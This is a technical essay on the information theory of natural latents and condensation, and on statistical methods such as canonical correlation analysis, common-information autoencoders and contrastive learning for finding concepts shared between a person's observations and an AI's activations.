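An identity links the two kinds of error in approximate natural latents. It uses the *stochastic redundancy error*, I(L;X₂|X₁), which measures only what the second view would add to what the first reveals about L. The previous sections measured redundancy error with H(L|X₁), which is all the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing the first view. The two measures differ by H(L|X₁,X₂), the uncertainty that remains after seeing both views.

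If L includes the result of a coin toss that neither view recorded, the toss adds 1 bit to H(L|X₁) and nothing to the stochastic error. The difference matters most for continuous quantities such as temperature or the bias of Carol's coin. For these, H(L|X₁) is infinite, but a second set of noisy data adds only a finite amount of information. The stochastic error is never larger than H(L|X₁), so any lower limit on the stochastic error is also a lower limit on H(L|X₁).

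The identity follows from the chain rule. Both views together reveal what X₁ reveals about L plus what X₂ adds, so

I(L;X₂|X₁) = I(L;X₁,X₂) − I(L;X₁)

For the other redundancy error, write what L and X₂ jointly reveal about X₁ in two ways:

I(X₁;X₂) + I(L;X₁|X₂) = I(L;X₁) + I(X₁;X₂|L)

Solve the second equation for I(L;X₁|X₂) and add it to the first. The terms in I(L;X₁) cancel, which gives the sum rule:

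I(L;X₂|X₁) + I(L;X₁|X₂) = I(L;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|L)

The last term is the mediation error. So the total redundancy error is the information L carries about the views, minus what the views share, plus what L leaves unexplained. This identity holds for every distribution and every latent. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) uses it, rearranged, as a step in a proof.

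With no mediation error, the smallest possible total redundancy error is C − I(X₁;X₂). For the bit flipped 10% of the time, this is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits per view. H(L|X₁) for Wyner's hidden bit is larger, at 0.298 bits, because even both readings together leave some doubt about its value.

If the redundancy error is zero, the mediation error must be at least I(X₁;X₂) − K. Zero redundancy error means that neither view adds anything about L once the other is known, so the probabilities for L must be the same at both ends of every line in the graph, and therefore throughout each component. L can then carry at most K bits about the views. For the flipped bit, K is 0, so L explains none of the 0.531 bits that the views share.

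### The best trade-off for Gaussian views

Between these two extremes, one can accept some mediation error in return for a smaller redundancy error. The exact terms of this trade are known when the views are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve together and a single correlation r describes how they are related. Two thermometers in the vault, one for the owner and one for the AI, might come close to this. Any combination of readings is possible unless r is exactly 1 or −1, so K is 0. For positive r, the other two measures are

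I(X₁;X₂) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)) and C = ½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 − r))

When r = 0.9, the thermometers share 1.20 bits, but fully explaining their dependence takes 2.12 bits. By the sum rule, the difference of 0.93 bits is the total redundancy error of the best perfect mediator, or about 0.46 bits per view.

Sula and Gastpar found the least information that a latent can carry if its mediation error may be as large as *e* bits. Let *s* = √(1 − 2^(−2*e*)), which is the correlation between two Gaussian variables that share *e* bits. For *e* up to I(X₁;X₂), the minimum is

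½ log₂[(1 + r)(1 − s) / ((1 − r)(1 + s))]

They proved that no latent of any kind, Gaussian or not, can do better. Combining this formula with the sum rule, a step that dates only from 2026, gives the trade-off between the two errors. Most of the factors cancel, and the least redundancy error per view is

½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 + s))

More precisely, this is the smallest possible value for the larger of the two redundancy errors. A latent that reaches this value is a hidden Gaussian variable such that each thermometer's reading is a multiple of it plus noise, and the two noises have correlation *s*. This latent explains all of the dependence between the readings except the *e* bits due to the correlated noises.

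The first small amount of mediation error allowed reduces the redundancy error the most. At r = 0.9, leaving 0.05 of the 1.20 shared bits unexplained lowers the redundancy error from 0.46 to 0.30 bits per view. Leaving 0.5 bits unexplained lowers it to 0.08. The two errors are equal when *s* = r/(1 + r), at about 0.18 bits each. No latent over these thermometers can have all three errors below that level, which rises to about 0.21 bits as r approaches 1.

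A complete explanation may not be worth having when the views are weakly related. At r = 0.5, the thermometers share only 0.21 bits, and the best perfect mediator has a redundancy error of 0.29 bits per view. The error exceeds the shared information whenever r is below about 0.62.

### Why half a bit remains

With no mediation error, *s* is 0 and the smallest possible redundancy error per view is ½ log₂(1 + r). This error grows as the views become more alike and approaches half a bit as r approaches 1. At r = 1 it drops to 0, because the two readings are identical and either one can serve as the latent.

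This follows from averaging, though it seems paradoxical. If two equally good thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors, averaging their readings roughly halves the variance of the estimate from one reading alone. For a Gaussian estimate, halving the variance adds half a bit of information, whether the thermometers are accurate to a degree or to a thousandth of a degree. The second reading adds nothing only when the thermometers have no error.

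The same effect appears without any Gaussian assumption when Alice and Bob separately roll the same biased die and record only whether each roll is a six. Suppose every value for the chance of a six is equally likely before any rolls. This chance explains all the dependence between their records, so it has no mediation error. After Alice has seen 10 rolls of her own, 10 rolls from Bob add 0.42 bits about the chance. Bob's rolls add 0.49 bits when each of them has 100 rolls and 0.499 bits when each has 1,000, approaching a limit of 0.5 bits. If they record all six faces, the die has five independent probabilities, and the limit is five times as large, or 2.5 bits.

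Half a bit is a small loss when the views share a lot. With 1,000 rolls each, Alice's and Bob's records of sixes share about 3.9 bits, like Carol's two batches of flips, so their estimates of the chance of a six differ only in the last digits. As two thermometers improve, the information they share grows without limit, while the redundancy error never exceeds half a bit. The result shows that two noisy observers can't have exactly the same fully explanatory concept, but an anchor only has to be redundant. For two accurate thermometers, "above 50°C" can be a good anchor if the temperature is rarely close to 50°C, even though it leaves most of their dependence unexplained.

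### Concepts with several components

Most concepts have more than one feature. Canonical correlation analysis, a change of coordinates, turns two lists of jointly Gaussian measurements into pairs, each with its own correlation and independent of the others. One then has to decide how to divide the permitted mediation error among the pairs.

*Common Information Components Analysis* (Gastpar and Sula, 2020) shows that the best latent drops components one at a time as it is allowed to leave more of the shared information unexplained. Suppose the owner and the AI each estimate three independent features of an intruder, and their estimates have correlations of 0.9 for position, 0.6 for height and 0.3 for weight. The estimates share 1.59 bits in total. If the limit on unexplained information is below 0.20 bits, the best latent includes all three features. Between 0.20 and 0.71 bits, it leaves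 out weight. Between 0.71 and 1.59 bits, it includes only position, and above that a constant is enough.

These figures come from choosing one level *s* for all the features. For each feature with a correlation above *s*, the latent explains just enough to bring the remaining correlation down to *s*. It leaves out features whose correlation was already below *s*. By the sum rule, this latent also has the smallest total redundancy error possible for its mediation error.

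The theory predicts that if two observers' views become less correlated as they move apart, and the permitted mediation error stays the same, their best shared concept will lose whole features one after another. An AI whose view differs greatly from a person's might then share information with that person about an intruder's position but not the intruder's weight. Each feature gradually becomes less precise until no information about it remains, so only the number of features changes in steps. One could test this by training neural networks on increasingly different views of the same scenes and counting the dimensions they still share. However, the theory describes the best possible latent, which training may not produce.

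### What the Gaussian assumption costs

The half-bit limit depends on the shared quantity being continuous. Suppose two sensors watch a lamp that is on half the time. Each reads +3 if the lamp is on and −3 if it is off, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the sensors is 0.9, the same as for the thermometers. The lamp's state explains all of the dependence between them, and either sensor alone leaves only about 0.006 bits of that state unknown, even by the stricter measure H(L|X₁). The best perfect mediator for the thermometers has an error about 80 times as large. Noisy views can therefore share a concept like "the lamp is on" almost perfectly, but they lose about half a bit per dimension when the concept has many fine gradations.

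For pairs that are not Gaussian, the formulas above give only a bound. Sula and Gastpar (2021) prove that C is at least the value for Gaussian variables with the same correlation, minus the KL divergence of the actual distribution from that Gaussian one. This bound is exact for the lamp sensors, where the Gaussian value is 2.12 bits, the divergence is about 1.12 bits, and C is 1.00 bit. In other cases the divergence can be so large that the bound falls to zero and is useless.

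A Gaussian calculation can also miss a shared variable entirely. In an example from Gastpar and Sula, the owner and the AI are each assigned a copy of a secret bit, and the two copies are similar but not identical. Each observer sees two bits, one giving the result of their own coin toss and the other indicating whether that result differs from their copy. Any two of the four bits are independent, so every correlation is zero and nothing is shared under a Gaussian model. Yet each observer can recover their copy of the secret by combining their two bits.

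The exact trade-off between a latent's information and its mediation error is rarely known outside the Gaussian case. Even for a single bit that is sometimes flipped, Gastpar and Sula reported only a bound and a conjecture for the least information needed at a given error. The problem is hard because a mixture of two perfect mediators is not usually a perfect mediator, so standard optimization methods do not apply.

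### Can a deterministic latent always replace a stochastic one?

The trade-off above uses the stochastic redundancy error, but the translation theorem needs H(L|X₁) to be small, which is a stricter condition. A latent that meets the weaker condition is called a *stochastic* natural latent, and one that meets the stricter condition is called a *deterministic* natural latent. Lorell's computer-checked proof shows that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with a total error at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's.

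With the bit flipped 10% of the time, the change increases the total error, which is the sum of the mediation error and both redundancy errors. Among functions of the two readings, the best under the stricter conditions is a copy of one reading, with a total error of 0.469 bits, compared with 0.531 for a constant. Now suppose a stochastic latent takes the readings' shared value 96% of the time and the opposite value 4% of the time when they agree, and is a coin toss when they disagree. Its total stochastic error is 0.269 bits, so the deterministic latent's error is about 1.7 times as large.

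Accounts from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether this factor has a limit, because Wentworth and Lorell's first proof failed. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they tried to transform any stochastic latent into a deterministic one through steps that each increased the error only slightly. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood showed that one of the steps could increase the error without limit.

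That invalidated the proof but did not refute the claim. In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood still described the general question as open in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, which they wrote as Alfred and Jeremy. They had searched numerically for pairs of variables that would make the factor large. The largest factor they found was about 1.82 for variables with two values and about 1.79 for those with three. They warned that their searches often got stuck on latents that were not the best, and that this happened more often as the number of values increased.

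They also explained why an easy proof fails. For any pair of views, a constant or a copy of one view gives a deterministic latent whose total error is at most the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A reader pointed out that all three can be large even when an exact natural latent exists. For example, two strings of 200 random bits might match in the first 100 places and be independent in the rest. The first 100 bits are an exact natural latent, but a constant or a copy of either string has an error of 100 bits. A general proof therefore needs a way to find the shared part.

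Lorell settled the question in August 2026 with a proof that covers any two variables with finitely many possible values, which includes any pair of digital readings. A reader who had formally stated the conjecture himself before the proof appeared confirmed that it proves his version too. Readers later extended the result to any number of variables, with a factor that depends on how many there are.

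For two variables, the smallest factor that works is unknown. It is at most 96, and a computer-checked counterexample shows that it cannot be below about 1.95. For the thermometers with r = 0.9, a realistic level of noise, the smallest total stochastic error is about 0.55 bits. A factor of 96 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 53 bits, but a constant latent already has an error of 1.20 bits. Even a factor of 2 would guarantee only 1.10 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee a useful deterministic latent at this noise level.

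The theorem also limits only the total error. A stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, is false. In the flipped-bit example, a stochastic latent that reveals X₁ 10% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.478 bits and a total redundancy error of 0.047 bits. A constant latent has a higher mediation error, 0.531 bits. Any other function of the two readings has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, ten times that of the stochastic latent. This ratio rises to 100 if the stochastic latent reveals X₁ only 1% of the time, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

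## Does the guarantee survive when predictions differ or concepts interlock?

The translation theorem assumes that predictors agree exactly, which real predictors never do. Wentworth and Lorell let the theorem's other conditions hold approximately, but not this one. The theorem also treats whatever Alice wants to translate as a single variable, whereas ordinary concepts interlock. For example, a branch is part of a tree, which is part of a forest. Disagreement about predictions can destroy the guarantee, but only when it is large by a measure we can calculate. Interlocking concepts can still be translated, though narrow ones may need to be translated together with broader ones.

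### A small disagreement with a large effect

Wentworth published a counterexample to the approximate version in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). To put it in terms of the vault, suppose the camera sends an image of a million bits down a cable, with every possible image equally likely. X₁ is the image sent and X₂ is the image received. Under hypothesis P₀, the cable copies the image perfectly. Under hypothesis Q₀, it is broken and delivers random static. Alice is almost certain of P₀ and Bob of Q₀, but each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Their distributions P and Q are therefore

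P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)Q₀

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average evidence, in bits, that data drawn from P provide for P over Q. Alice expects matching images, and Bob assigns any matching pair about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that she does, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits, by the same reasoning. Both are small compared with the two million bits in a pair of images.

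Alice's natural latent is the image itself. It mediates perfectly, and the image sent determines it completely. The image received determines it to within about a billionth of a bit, because the cable loses the million bits only once in a quadrillion cases. Bob's natural latent is a constant, which is trivially redundant and leaves about a billionth of a bit of dependence unexplained. Both latents are nearly perfect, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, so Bob has no counterpart to her concept.

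If the images have N bits and the other hypothesis has probability 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits and the divergence is about M bits. N can therefore grow almost exponentially with M while both latents stay nearly perfect, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) compares this problem to the 1% fault that destroys exact sharing. Approximate definitions tolerate that fault but don't help with this problem.

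### How much disagreement the theorem tolerates

The proof uses identical predictions only to carry the redundancy of Alice's concept over into Bob's model. That step fails here because Bob expects static, so in his model the received image provides no information about the image sent.

This step survives a small disagreement between Alice's and Bob's predictions, but not a large one. Suppose Alice is certain that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and D(P‖Q) is *k* bits. Sorting all outcomes into "match" and "mismatch" cannot increase the divergence, so log₂(1/Q(match)) ≤ *k*, and Bob must give a match a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. If *k* is 0.01, that probability is at least 99.3%, and any perfect mediator in Bob's model leaves at most about 0.06 bits of a yes-or-no concept unknown. If *k* is 1, the probability could be as low as one half, which guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no concept. If *k* is 50,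 the probability could be as low as 2⁻⁵⁰, which is its value in the counterexample.

So the theorem still holds when the total disagreement is well below one bit. But small disagreements, like small prediction losses, add up over a million pixels, so it helps to compare the two agents' predictions about the concept instead of the pixels. If Bob's latent mediates between two films, it also mediates between any summaries of them, such as the average brightness of each. Alice and Bob can then disagree about most of the detail, as long as both expect the two halves of the room to be bright or dark together.

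### Proposed repairs

Perhaps KL divergence is the wrong measure of agreement. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* instead measures how much information one sample gives about which of two equally likely distributions it came from, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. A single pair of images almost always settles whether it came from P or Q, so by this measure Alice and Bob are about as far apart as two agents can be. Wentworth agreed that the two distributions seem very different, but he wanted to keep KL divergence because it fits the mathematics of thermodynamics, which he hoped to use later. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to prove a different result: redrawing a latent from its distribution given one observable produces a new latent whose errors are each at most five times the original's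 total error. Lorell was not sure whether the rest of the theory should switch measures too.

Another repair is to have both agents construct their latents by the same recipe. For each observable, the agent draws a fresh value from its distribution given the other observables, and the fresh values together form the latent. If the observables are two batches of rolls of a biased die, the agent infers the bias from the second batch and simulates a new first batch, then does the reverse. The simulated batches keep the information about the bias that the real ones share and replace the rest with new noise. If a good natural latent exists, this *resampled latent* is not much worse.

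Call the resampled latent X′ and the number of observables *n*. Wentworth's post proves that

E[D(P(X′|X) ‖ Q(X′|X))] ≤ *n* D(P‖Q)

The fresh values are independent given the observations, so the left side is a sum of *n* terms, one for each observable given the others. By the chain rule, each term equals D(P‖Q) minus the divergence between the agents' predictions for the other observables. That divergence cannot be negative, so no term exceeds D(P‖Q).

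For the cable, the bound is 100 bits. Alice's resampled latent is almost always two copies of the image, while Bob's is almost always two unrelated pieces of static. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the images, but the agents' interpretations of a given value differ by only about 100 bits on average. If the latent were two identical images, both agents would conclude that the cable had delivered that image.

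This agreement is weaker than it sounds. If the latent consisted of two different images, Alice would be almost certain that the camera had sent one of them, and Bob would have learned nothing. The KL divergence between their beliefs would still be only about 100 bits, so the repair keeps the tolerance for drastic disagreement that caused the problem.

The theory could instead use a single distribution, the environment's true one. Both agents would look for latents that are natural under it, as far as they can tell, although neither can observe all of it. This suits the search for anchors, which already relies on one joint distribution estimated from records, but the results still hold only for conditions like those recorded.

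*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with program length. Let K(x|y) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x when given y. The observations are now particular strings x₁, …, xₙ, and the latent is another string, Λ, from which a short extra program for each observation can print it. The two conditions become:

- Λ mediates if Λ and the extra programs for all the strings have nearly the least possible total length.
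- Λ is redundant if, for each string separately, Λ and one extra program have nearly the least length that can print that string.

A variable is redundant here if including it in the description of any one string makes that description almost no longer. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then K(Λ′|Λ) is close to zero, so a short program computes Λ′ from Λ.

In the vault, the data would be one particular pair of long images. If the images match, that image is the shared latent, and if they are unrelated, a blank can serve as the latent. Alice's and Bob's opinions about the cable no longer matter, but the two people must have exactly the same data. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that prints a string.

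### When a small update should change concepts

Readers of Wentworth's post questioned whether natural latents should be robust to small updates at all. One imagined two rival theories of how to predict brain activity, and a short paper with an experiment that decides between them. The paper contains little information compared with a brain, but researchers who read it would be right to reorganise their concepts. Similarly, 50 bits is about the information in a random eight-character password, but a 50-bit message that the cable is broken should change how the owner interprets the received images.

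*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the theory, and adds that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, since they make different predictions. One test image would settle the cable question. Under Bob's favoured hypothesis, a match has a probability of 2 to the power of minus one million, so seeing one would easily overcome his 50 bits of doubt. But a person often consults an AI because it has evidence the person lacks, such as the empty scale in the vault, so their predictions differ just when the person needs the translation.

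Another reader doubted that a realistic agent would form one latent for a mixture of incompatible hypotheses. It would more likely keep separate concepts for each hypothesis and a probability for each. Bob would then have one variable for whether the cable works and another for the image it delivers if it does. Together these mediate exactly in his model, and whenever the cable works they determine Alice's latent. This is arguably the best answer to the counterexample, because a translation can then hold under one hypothesis even if Bob thinks it very unlikely, but both agents must have considered that hypothesis.

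### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* covers agents with many related concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a library of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the less text this takes in total, the better the library. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk has to fetch all of it even for a simple question. Writing a separate notebook for every question duplicates whatever the answers have in common. The best library puts shared material in shared notebooks, so that one on differential equations helps to answer questions about both fluids and populations.

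In the probabilistic version, the questions are variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents. Each latent Y_S has a *scope* S, the set of variables to which it contributes. The latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it. For a set T of questions, the *conditioned score* is

score(T) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose scopes strictly contain S)

where the sum covers every S that overlaps T. The conditioning reflects the fact that the clerk always fetches the broader notebooks along with the narrower ones, so the narrower ones need not repeat them. The score can never be less than H(X_T), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every T.

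In one example, 36 points on a plane always form four clusters, arranged in two groups of nearby clusters. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. A good condensation has one latent for the shape, whose scope is all 36 points, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the remaining detail of each point. A question about one point then involves only four latents. A neural network that turns one random vector into all 36 points could make the same predictions, but a question about any point would require the whole vector. The score therefore distinguishes between models that make the same predictions but are organised differently.

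A perfect condensation exists only if the latents meet two conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation at every level. Each variable in a latent's scope must determine that latent on its own, and latents may depend on each other only through latents with larger scopes. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that any excess in the score is the sum of two errors, one for each condition. One is the dependence among the retrieved latents that the hierarchy doesn't explain, and the other is the uncertainty about those latents that remains once the answers are known. In the clustering example, the second error is not zero, because one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre and an even rougher idea of its shape.

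Some data have no good condensation, even approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two fair coins and X₃ is whether they match. Any two of these determine the third, but no two share any information. If each variable has its own latent, a question about all three takes 3 bits when 2 would be enough. If X₃ has no latent of its own and relies on the two coins' latents, a question about X₃ alone takes 2 bits instead of 1.

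### Why narrow concepts need broad ones

Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two condensations of the same variables, Alice's and Bob's. If both are perfect, then for every scope S, Alice's latents with scope S or larger determine Bob's latents with scope S or larger, and vice versa. The proof uses the rule that a mediator determines every redundant variable, and applies it once for each variable after the first.

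Suppose S contains X₁, X₂ and X₃. X₁ alone determines all of Alice's latents with scope S or larger. Bob's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, so they also determine these latents of Alice's. The same is true of his latents that contribute to X₂. These two collections are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents must already determine Alice's. Repeating the step with X₃ leaves only Bob's latents that contribute to all three variables, which are the ones with scope S or larger.

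Under the theorem, translating one of Alice's latents may require more than one of Bob's. Suppose Alice records the centre of each cluster by its coordinates on the page, while Bob records its offset from the centre of its group. Both methods get the same score, since a reader will already have the group's centre. But if Bob says only "three centimetres to the left", Alice cannot tell where the cluster is without his latent for the group. The latent with the largest scope, here the shape of the clusters, has nothing above it, so it translates by itself.

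### Converting between the two theories

With only two observations, condensation and natural latents are almost the same theory. A natural latent N becomes a condensation if we set its scope to both observations and keep each whole observation as a private latent. If N has a mediation error of *m* bits and redundancy errors of at most *r* bits, the score exceeds its minimum by at most *m* + *r* bits. Conversely, if the excess is never more than ε bits, the shared latent has a mediation error and redundancy errors of at most ε bits each. The broken cable is therefore a counterexample for condensation too. Condensation also assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities.

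With more observations, a condensation can contain structure that no single natural latent captures. The shape of the clusters does not mediate between points in the same cluster, because those points also share a centre. All the shared latents together do mediate, but you can learn little about one group's position from a point in the other group. The shared latents therefore meet only a weaker form of redundancy, in which you can learn roughly as much about them from any 35 of the 36 points as from all 36. Among the points of a single cluster, the shape, the group's centre and the cluster's centre together are closer to a natural latent, but only to the precision with which you can estimate them from one point.

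If a person's observations and an AI's internal state are the only two variables, condensation finds one shared latent and no hierarchy. To find a hierarchy, a researcher must split the data into smaller parts, such as separate sensors or regions of a room, and the person and the AI must both accept that division. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) says they must agree that these variables exist, but need not agree on every question about them.

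The division into variables matters even more when condensation uses program length instead of probability. In Demski's example of repeated flips of a biased coin, a single flip takes a whole bit to write down, however biased the coin is. Recording the bias therefore saves space only if each variable is a long run of flips.

### When concepts match one to one

Requiring every observation to reveal every latent above it is too strict for most data. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore requires only that any large enough part of a latent's scope reveal it. In its example, several dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. A die's bias can be learned from many of these sums together, but not from any one of them.

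How closely two such condensations match depends on how much the scopes within each one differ from one another. Eisenstat describes three results informally, without full proofs. If both agents' scopes differ enough, Alice's latents and Bob's match one to one. If only Bob's scopes do, each of his latents matches a set of hers. If neither agent's scopes do, a small set of one agent's latents still determines each latent of the other.

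Two concepts can be hard to separate when their scopes are too similar, as with a tree and one of its branches. Someone who catches a few scattered glimpses of a large tree may learn its overall shape without seeing a particular branch. But if that branch makes up much of the tree, anyone who hasn't seen it will misjudge the overall shape.

Eisenstat's other example is a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. Given its position at any step, its earlier and later movements are independent, so an agent can organise the walk by recording its position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. If Alice starts with step 500 and Bob with step 520, her broadest latent leaves about 3.2 bits of his broadest latent unknown, because the walk moves between those steps. She can recover most of that information from her latents for nearby steps. In such a case, even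 the broadest concepts need not match one to one.

### Consequences for anchors

A broad variable is often the safer anchor, because a narrow one may have no fixed meaning without it. Suppose the AI in the vault stores the building's average temperature and each room's difference from it, while the owner thinks of each room's actual temperature. The average translates directly, but the AI's value of +3 for the vault means 21°C only if the average is 18°C. An error in translating the average would carry over to every room.

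A probe can hide this dependence. If a researcher trains a probe on the AI's variable for the vault during a week when the average stays at 18°C, the probe will learn to translate +3 as 21°C and will seem accurate. If the average then falls to 12°C, the probe will still translate +3 as 21°C, although the vault is now at 15°C. The researcher would discover the mistake only by testing the probe while the average varies.

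## How are shared variables found, and does finding one show that the AI uses it?

The search for shared variables starts with paired records of the AI's view and the person's view in many situations. The AI's view is a list of activations, which anyone with access to the network can copy out. A person's concepts can't be copied out this way, so something else has to represent the person's view.

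The simplest stand-in is a set of labels, such as "open" or "closed" for the vault door. Labels are precise, but somebody has to choose the concept in advance, so researchers can use them to test a candidate anchor but not to discover one. Similarity judgements don't require that choice. People see three scenes at a time and pick the odd one out, and from many such answers a researcher can map the scenes so that similar ones lie close together. The map reflects people's concepts without naming them. Ordinary-language descriptions supply names, but any one description leaves out most of what its writer saw. *SmartCLIP* (2025), a method for matching images with captions, therefore estimates which of the underlying concepts each caption covers.

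Researchers can find shared variables in brain recordings without using words. In *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data*, Koukuntla, Kaminsky and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of mice running along a track, and found that the variables the two regions shared encoded the animal's position. A similar comparison between a brain and a neural network seems possible, though brain recordings are noisy and cover only some of the cells.

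### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the change of coordinates behind the intruder example, is also the oldest way of finding what two views share. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, recount that the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936 to ask what schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores had in common. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the measurements in one view and a weighted sum of those in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It can be done in four steps:

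1. Subtract from each measurement its average over all situations.
2. Replace the measurements in each view with combinations of them that are uncorrelated with each other and have a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Compute the correlation of every whitened measurement in one view with every whitened measurement in the other, and arrange the results in a matrix.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of that matrix. It gives pairs of directions, one in each view, in order of how strongly they correlate.

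CCA can find a faint shared signal under strong interference. Suppose the owner's thermometer reads T, which has a variance of 1. One of the AI's activations equals T + F and another equals F, where F comes from the hum of a fan. F is unrelated to the temperature and has a variance of 100. The first activation alone has a correlation of only 0.1 with the owner's reading. CCA subtracts the second activation from the first and gets a correlation of 1. A method that looked for the largest variations in the activations would have found F instead of T.

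Weighted sums miss curved relationships, however. If an activation depends only on how far the temperature is from its average, in either direction, its correlation with the temperature can still be zero. Kernel CCA and deep CCA replace the weighted sums with more flexible functions, which in deep CCA are neural networks. But these functions can also produce correlations between views that share nothing.

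This problem arises even with weighted sums. A weighted sum of measurements, calculated for each of 1,000 recorded situations, gives a list of 1,000 numbers. If the AI's view has 4,096 activations, there are more weights to choose than numbers to match, so some weighted sum will usually reproduce any list, even 1,000 random digits. More generally, there is always a perfect correlation when the numbers of independent measurements in the two views add up to more than the number of situations. As Karakasis and Saad explain, kernel CCA with the popular Gaussian kernel practically always meets this condition. Without a penalty on complicated functions, all its correlations are 1 for any data. Deep CCA has a similar problem, because its networks can satisfy the training objective by mapping nearly every training sample to zero and giving each of the few others the same output in both views.

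A penalty helps, but the score then partly reflects the penalty. With a very narrow Gaussian kernel and a penalty weight of 0.1, even unrelated views score 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Karakasis and Saad conclude that such a score is informative only when compared with the score that unrelated views get under the same settings. A researcher can create unrelated views by shuffling the records, so that the owner's view of Monday is paired with the AI's view of Thursday. The correlation should also hold in situations that were not used in the fitting.

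### An autoencoder with common and private parts

CCA keeps what the views share and discards the rest. An autoencoder can keep both, in separate places. It consists of an encoder, which compresses data into a few latents, and a decoder, which reconstructs the data from them. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, built one for pairs of views in order to approximate the common information of Gács and Körner. Each view has its own encoder, which produces some common latents and some private ones. The decoder reconstructs each view from the common latents and that view's private latents. Training minimises

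reconstruction error + λD + β_c R_c + β_u R_u

Here D is the KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions for the common latents, so it is zero only if the distributions are identical. R_c and R_u penalize the information in the common and private latents, and λ, β_c and β_u weight the terms.

Two penalties in training separate the shared information from the private. Suppose each pair of images shows an object of the same shape on floors of different colours. If one encoder put the floor colour into the common latents, the other could not match it and D would rise, so the colour has to go into the private latents. The shape could go into either, since both images show it. Kleinman and colleagues therefore set β_u higher than β_c, so that information is penalised more heavily in the private latents than in the common ones. They point out that without this difference, all the information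 would end up in the private latents. Their training procedure also picks at random which encoder supplies the common latents to the decoder, so that these latents must be computable from either view alone.

In a test on computer-generated scenes, the method separated shared features from private ones very well, though not perfectly. Both images had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, while the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. The common latents contained 2.73 of the 3 bits needed to specify the size, 1.98 of the 2 bits for the shape, 3.83 of the 3.91 bits for the angle, and nothing about the colours. The private latents contained 3.31 of the 3.32 bits for each colour, and 0.19 to 0.37 bits about each shared feature.

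The paper also proves that the method recovers the common information, but the proof assumes that β_c is 0, β_u is below 1 and the networks can express any function. The experiment instead set β_c to 0.1 and β_u to 10. A little noise reduces the exact common information to zero, so the method is useful on real sensors only because it penalises disagreement instead of forbidding it. The amount of disagreement allowed depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

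Private information can also leak into the common latents, because it improves the reconstruction. According to Koukuntla and colleagues, in several earlier methods a better reconstruction can outweigh a worse match between the views. Karakasis and Saad describe one remedy, which is to reconstruct each view only from the other view's encoding. If the AI's encoding has to reconstruct the owner's description of the vault, details that only the AI can detect don't help, so training doesn't favor including them.

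### Contrastive learning on pairs

Contrastive learning turns the search into a matching game. Take a batch of N situations, encode the owner's description and the AI's activations for each, and compute the similarity *s* between every description and every set of activations. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP, a well-known model trained on images and captions, works this way. For one description, the loss is

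−log₂ [exp(*s*_true/τ) / Σ exp(*s*/τ)]

where the sum runs over all N candidates and τ controls how sharply the game distinguishes between them. The fraction is the probability that the encoders give to the right partner. Without the false pairs, the encoders could win by giving every situation the same code.

With four candidates and no information about which is the right partner, the encoders give each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. If they always find the right partner, the loss is 0. With N candidates, log₂ N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the views, so with a batch of 256 the bound can't exceed 8 bits, even if the views share more.

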